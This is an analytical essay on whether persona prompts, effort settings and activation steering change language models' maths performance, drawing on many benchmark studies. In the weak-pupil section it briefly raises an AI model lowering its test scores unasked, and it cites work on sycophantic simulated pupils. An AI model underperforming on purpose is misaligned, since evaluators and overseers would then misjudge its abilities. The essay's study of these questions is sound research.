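Reasoning models already do much of what the winning prompt asks for. On MATH-500, the reasoning models that Nyandwi and colleagues tested corrected themselves in 55% of responses and expressed uncertainty in 44%, compared with 13% and 8% for the other models. A prompt asking for these habits should therefore add less to a reasoning model.

The results for Gao and colleagues' second solver, Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, fit this expectation. The best prompt they found raised its AIME 2025 score from 35.63% to 36.98%, a gain of less than one standard error. Its score rose about 2 points on AIME 2026 and the November HMMT, and fell half a point on the February HMMT.

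But this solver is also less than half the size of the other. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that persona effects on GSM8K were largest in models with 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, so size can matter in either direction. The prompts also differed, as the best one for the smaller solver describes a "human-like mathematical thinker" and lists things to avoid, such as brute force, but doesn't ask for a verbose stream of thought. A fair test would give the raw-thinking prompt to one model with its thinking mode on and then off.

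Asking a reasoning model to express more doubt can lower its accuracy. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to voice constant uncertainty, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. The instruct version of that model had gained 7 points on AIME 2025 from a prompt that invited doubts but also asked for many other things. The benchmarks and wording differ, but this contrast would be expected if the thinking version already hesitated as much as was useful.

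The largest test of an expert persona on reasoning models uses law-school admission questions, which involve logic and reading but no maths. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 of these questions to eight models under three prompts. One was the plain question, another gave the model the role of an instructor with a perfect score and a method to follow, and the third told the model to give only the letter of the answer.

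| Model | Plain question | Expert persona and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference. The leading models had almost no room to improve. The two distilled models had plenty, but the persona raised one model's score by 1.2 points and lowered the other's by 1.5. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, saw broad gains from any persona in two models of the same kind.

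The last column shows scores with hidden reasoning switched off, which the step-by-step studies did not measure. Forbidding a visible explanation changed no model's score by more than half a point, but switching off hidden reasoning lowered GPT-5's score to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's to 95.4% on the same questions.

Instructions about the reasoning itself may also have little effect. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that large reasoning models often fail to follow instructions while they reason, and that rewording the instruction made no significant difference. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), telling a chemistry model to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more never improved its accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 1.03 points, and mostly fell. The model's baseline accuracy was between 29% and 41% at different stages of training,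 so it had room to improve.

### Personas compared with effort settings

Many developers now let users set how much a given model reasons, at levels such as low or high. This setting, usually called reasoning effort, changes scores on contest problems far more than any persona has.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran two OpenAI models on AIME 2026 with ten attempts per problem. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports AIME 2025 scores for two of OpenAI's open models. The table lists these results alongside the prompts from Gao and colleagues.

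| Change | Model | Contest | Before | After | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the confident expert prompt | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 47.0% | 47.2% | +0.2 |
| Add the raw-thinking prompt | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 47.0% | 54.0% | +7.0 |
| Add the best prompt found | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | AIME 2025 | 35.6% | 37.0% | +1.4 |
| Effort from low to high | gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 92.5% | +42.1 |
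| Effort from low to high | gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 91.7% | +54.6 |
| Effort from none to extra high | GPT-5.6-luna | AIME 2026 | 25.3% | 96.7% | +71.4 |
| Effort from none to extra high | GPT-5.6-terra | AIME 2026 | 7.3% | 97.0% | +89.7 |

The models differ from row to row, so the table can't give an exact ratio. But gpt-oss-20b at low effort started from about the same score as Qwen3-1.7B and gained 40 times as much. At high effort, these models can gain only 3 to 8 more points.

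Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. A model can also fail problems at a higher setting that it solved at a lower one. When the model Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it solved 21 questions it hadn't solved before but failed all four attempts at each of 5 that it had. Some of these reversals may be due to chance.

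A persona experiment also has to control for how much the model reasons. Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* that a novice or doubtful persona can greatly lengthen a model's hidden reasoning, even on a task it would otherwise finish with little reasoning. If an experimenter compares expert and novice personas and records only the scores, a difference could come entirely from the amount of reasoning rather than the claimed skill.

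## Does the wording change what a model can do, or only what it shows?

Gao and colleagues' prompt asking for raw, verbose thinking raised a small model's AIME 2025 score from 47% to 54%. Because the score is an average over 64 responses, it doesn't show whether the model began to solve problems it could never solve before or solved the same problems more often.

### Style, reliability and reach

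A prompt has a style effect when the model writes differently but solves the same problems at the same rate, for example when its stated confidence rises but its accuracy doesn't. A prompt has a reliability effect when it changes how often the model reaches an answer it could already reach on some attempts. The toy arithmetic model that computed a true and a false answer and then selected one would show this effect if a prompt changed which one it selected. A prompt has a reach effect when the model solves problems it would otherwise almost never solve.

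A model's ability includes everything it can do with at least one prompt, so by definition no prompt can add to it. The practical question is whether a persona lets the model solve problems that it wouldn't solve from the plain question, however many times it tried.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, but it could still change what the model can do. The weights determine how the model responds to a text, and a different text leads to a different calculation, just as a computer's processor can run a new program without itself changing.

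In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that a specially constructed transformer can compute anything computable if the prompt supplies the program. Ordinary chat models aren't built that way. They also prove that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every possible task with the help of prompts of practical length. If a transformer can't do a long task unaided, a much shorter prompt will very probably not help, because the prompt has little influence on the later part of a long output.

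By that result, one line about expertise should do little for a two-page proof. But in the theorem, solving a task means giving a high probability to one prescribed text, whereas a maths grader accepts any solution that ends in the right number. The prompt "Let's think step by step" has raised scores even though it is shorter than almost any solution. Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even if fifty personas fail on a problem, another prompt might work.

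### Counting successes over many attempts

Repeated attempts can separate reliability from reach. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a prompt raises *p*, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 40% to 50%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 99.4% to 99.9%. The model could already solve the problem, and the prompt makes it do so more reliably. If another prompt raises *p* from 0% to 10%, the average score rises by the same 10 points, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 0% to 65%.

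In practice it is hard to establish that a model's success rate *p* on a problem is zero. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 3%. A model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, so a set of problems that it failed ten times will include many on which it was just unlucky. It would solve some of these on a second run with any prompt, so the experimenter has to rerun the plain prompt as well.

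Lucky guesses also count as successes. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Even on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Researchers have mostly applied this test to training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model could solve 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards. All 19 were among the original 23. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Gemma 3 4B after three rounds of self-improvement training. On MATH-500, success on a single attempt rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while success within 32 attempts rose from 93.8% to 94.0%. On the logic puzzles of the KK benchmark, single-attempt success rose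 by 13 points and success within 32 attempts by less than one point.

Training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, though. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model attempted each AIME question 1,024 times before training on maths and 1,024 times after. On one question about an area, it went from no correct responses to 24, far more than guessing would produce. On three other questions, the number of correct responses went from zero to one, from three to zero and from one to zero, changes that could all be luck.

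Most of these gains were in reliability, even though training changes the model's weights. A sentence of praise in the prompt would probably not do more, but an experiment with prompts is better evidence than this comparison.

The closest such experiment is in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The experiment gave GPT-4o-mini 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With the plain prompt, the model solved 73% of MATH problems. It solved 76% when the prompts included various solution ideas that it had written itself, and 79% when a group of four models had written the ideas.

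The scores are all whole percentages, so the test may have used only 100 problems. If so, the larger gain is about 1.4 standard errors, by the rule of thumb for paired runs. Ideas from other models also add outside knowledge, which a persona doesn't. The 3-point gain from the model's own ideas is a cleaner test of wording, and it is well within chance.

They report the effect of roles on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks:

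| Added to the prompt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1% |
| A role, such as mentor or innovator | 82.6% |
| Advice on how to solve problems | 89.9% |
| Lines from the nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* | 81.6% |

The figures fit a set of 397 tasks, which would make the gain two tasks from the role and 31 from the advice. Advice on method let the model solve more tasks within 100 attempts, while a role helped about as much as the nonsense poem. However, the tasks tested programming rather than maths, and the roles didn't claim skill in programming.

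Gao and colleagues generated 64 responses to each contest problem, enough for a test of this kind, but they report only averages. Their 7-point gain could mean that the model solved problems it couldn't solve before, that it more often solved problems it already could, or both.

### Models told to be bad at maths

If a model's score falls when it plays a weak pupil, the model may have become less able to solve the problems, or it may only be showing less of what it can do. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave seven models 100 GSM8K questions, three times each, in the role of a strong or a weak middle-school pupil. One-sentence descriptions had made no difference in early trials. The much longer final prompt for the weak pupil describes careless errors, anxiety and counting on fingers, and tells the model to make realistic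 mistakes. In a further condition, the model reread its response, judged whether it suited the pupil and revised it.

| Model | No persona | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
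| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The strong pupil's scores are all within 3 points of the baseline, which is less than one standard error on 100 questions. The weak pupil's scores range from equal to the baseline to 72 points below it.

For the reasoning model o1, the wording changed almost nothing but style. Its accuracy stayed at 99%, while GPT-4o rated the contrast between the two pupils' reasoning at an average of 2.7 on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). The researchers noticed that models, especially o1, often made a mistake in character and then corrected it. They suggest that this comes from training to reflect on errors. Another possible explanation is that o1 had solved the problem in its hidden reasoning before it started to write as the pupil.

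The persona prompt that lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 27% asked for mistakes, so a model that follows it well will score badly. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model lost the ability to solve the other problems. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and the same model scores 99% again in a new conversation without the persona. A model that can lower its score on request might also do so unasked in a test, so a low score alone is weak evidence of low ability.

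GPT-3.5's result is odd compared with the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which a single sentence about an unsure person lowered the model's GSM8K score by 24 points. Here, a long description of a struggling pupil lowered a later version's score by 1.7 points. One difference is that the model playing the pupil had to think aloud and annotate every mistake, so it still wrote out its working. If the unsure persona made the older version write less, that would explain some of its drop, but this is a guess.

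Senthil Kumar and colleagues also tried pupils with a stated race, because Gupta and colleagues had found in *Bias Runs Deep* (2024) that assigned identities could lower a model's scores on reasoning tests. Part of that drop came from abstentions, where the model declined to answer. An abstention loses the mark without any error in calculation, so that part of the drop is evidence about the model's willingness to answer, not its reasoning.

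In the newer experiment, adding a race to the weak-pupil prompt mostly restored accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%, depending on the race, and its score after revision rose from 27% to between 88% and 91%. Perhaps the extra description weakened the effect of the instruction to make mistakes. GPT-3.5 scored 72.0% as a weak white American pupil, 68.7% as an African American one and 68.0% as a Hispanic one. The researchers see possible bias in such gaps, but a 4-point gap is less than one standard error here.

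### Do the mistakes resemble those of pupils?

If a persona changed how a model does maths, the model should make the same errors as a real person of that kind. Real pupils' errors are often systematic. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 63 to 82 − 25, and will make the same mistake whenever a subtraction needs borrowing.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones on 631 multiple-choice questions from the American national assessment. Ten open models each played pupils at four skill levels, in the proportions typical of a real class. The correlation between the shares of simulated and real pupils who got each question right reached 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth.

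The simulations predicted fairly well which questions pupils would find hard, but they didn't necessarily make the same mistakes as pupils. A model can predict difficulty without reproducing how a child thinks, because long or fiddly questions are hard for everyone.

Models that were weaker at maths tended to simulate pupils better. Gemma 2 9B, which answers 72% of the questions correctly, reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B, which answers 93% correctly, reached 0.51 to 0.62. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with 81% of questions correct and correlations near 0.43. The overall tendency suggests that some of the simulated pupils' errors were the model's own. Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, also cites earlier work in which models' errors on maths problems didn't match those of students.

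Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether the persona holds a mistaken belief at all. Seven models played a pupil who had just given a wrong answer, and a teacher then responded in one of three ways. The teacher explained the actual misconception, explained a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. A pupil with a real misconception should mostly need the right explanation. The researchers measure this with a selective flip score:

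SFS = *F*(right explanation) − ½ [ *F*(wrong explanation) + *F*(no explanation) ]

where *F* is the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer. The ideal score is 1. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 91% of cases after the right explanation, 89% after the wrong one and 73% after none, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B switched in 92 to 94% of cases whatever the teacher said, and scored 0.01.

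The model could therefore still produce the correct answer while in character, and it did so after almost any hint of an error. This is good evidence that the weak persona hides ability without removing it. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions, because the prompt gave the model the pupil's wrong answer but not the belief behind it, so the model had to guess that belief and could hardly stick to it.

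Fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour did make the simulated pupils more stubborn, raising the score by up to 0.56. But changing the weights can also harm a model's performance outside the role. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that models trained on dialogues with students became worse at factual questions and reasoning.

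### Adding a role without the words

Researchers can also look at the model's activations to find out what a persona changes. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as mathematics or teaching.

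They ran 1,000 training questions through a model with and without a prompt casting it as an excellent maths teacher, in five different wordings. Each feature *i* then got a score for how strongly it responded to the role:

*s*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *β* *δ*ᵢ

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average rise in the feature's activation when the role is present, *δ*ᵢ is the rise in the share of questions on which the feature is active, and *β* sets the balance between them. The researchers kept the 15 features with the highest scores and combined them into a single direction, weighting each by its average activation under the role. To steer the model, they gave it the plain question and added this direction to the activations at the last token:

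**r**_new = **r** + *λ* Σ *α*ᵢ **v**ᵢ

Here **r** is the original activation, **v**ᵢ the direction of feature *i*, *α*ᵢ its weight and *λ* the strength of the change. The result was then rescaled to the length of **r**. The table shows accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt. Every condition included "Let's think step by step". The role column gives the accuracy for the best of the five wordings.

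| Model | Benchmark | Plain question | Teacher role | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 40.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SVAMP | 59.8% | 54.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 18.4% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SVAMP | 31.6% | 55.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 39.1% | 49.7% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SVAMP | 37.5% | 75.3% | 45.1% |

Steering raised all six scores. Gemma 2 9B gained 7.6 points on SVAMP, which is nearly five standard errors by the rule of thumb, but its gain on GSM8K was well under one standard error. The researchers used a different steering strength for each model and test, from 3 to 30 on the maths benchmarks, so some of the smaller gains may be partly due to tuning.

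The researchers present these features as the mechanism behind role-play prompts, but the scores don't fit that explanation well. For Gemma 2 9B on SVAMP, steering produced only a fifth of the role prompt's gain. For Llama, the role prompt lowered both scores while steering raised them, so steering can't be faithfully reproducing the prompt's effect.

The highest-ranked feature for maths represented the word "math", and others related to tutoring, problem solving and analytical thinking. In the examples the paper prints, steered responses often open with a line like "Math is a process" and then take more steps. One SVAMP problem is to find how many people can ride 20 Ferris wheels if each wheel has 19 seats and each seat holds 15 people. The unsteered response stopped at 19 × 15 = 285, the capacity of one wheel. The steered response also multiplied by 20 and got 5,700.

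These selected examples suggest that the role works partly through written steps, though the paper gives no count of how often such language appears. The opening line may also matter by itself, as the word "Okay" did for Olmo, by starting the kind of text that usually contains careful working.

The experiment can't directly test which problems the model is able to solve, because the model always picked the most probable token and so had one attempt per problem. But Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% on SVAMP with four worked examples in the prompt and no role. So when the teacher role raised the score from 37.5% to 75.3%, it brought out skill that the model also showed without a role. Adding the role to the examples lowered the score to 79.4%. Responses were also limited to 150 tokens, so the low score on the plain question may include solutions that were cut off.

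Steering shows that changing activations can change the answer, and activation patching can show where a prompt has its effect. An experimenter runs the same question with and without a persona, copies one component's activations from the persona run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) applies this method to personas. The most useful problems for testing whether a persona changes ability would be those the model solves only with the persona. If copying a component late in the network were enough to produce the right answer, the persona would probably be affecting the choice among answers. If only the early layers mattered, it might be changing the calculation.

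### When wording changes more than style

The best argument that wording can change what a model can do comes from prompts that ask for written steps. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model's layers allow, a model that has to answer immediately can only guess, however many attempts it gets. An instruction to write out the steps removes that limit without changing the weights. Wording can therefore determine whether a model is able to solve a problem, at least when the user's other instructions had ruled out showing its working. A chat model that already shows its working has much less to gain.

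Small gains in reliability can also add up to what looks like a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 500 steps and a prompt raises the chance of getting each one right from 98% to 99%. Success on a single attempt rises from 0.004% to 0.66%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 0.4% to 48%. For practical purposes, the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before. The studies of expert personas give no sign that telling a model it is skilled improves individual steps in this way, but such a gain would be easy to miss on GSM8K, where problems take only two to eight steps.

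A gain in reliability alone is still useful because most users ask once, and for them 50% accuracy is better than 40%, however the model would do over ten attempts. The gain can matter more when a program takes the most common of many answers. If 40% of responses are right and 45% agree on the same wrong answer, the program picks the wrong one. If the share of right responses rises to 50%, it picks the right one. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that, in general, voting with unlimited attempts succeeds only if the right answer is the most probable one. They found no consistent improvement when they combined varied prompts with voting on MATH.

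To test whether an expert persona lets a model solve problems it otherwise can't, an experimenter could collect problems that the model fails 200 times in a row with the plain question. The model would then make 200 new attempts at each problem with the plain question, 200 with the persona and 200 with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the persona raised the success rate on a problem from zero to 5%, it would produce about ten correct answers, and someone would have to read those solutions to check that they weren't guesses.
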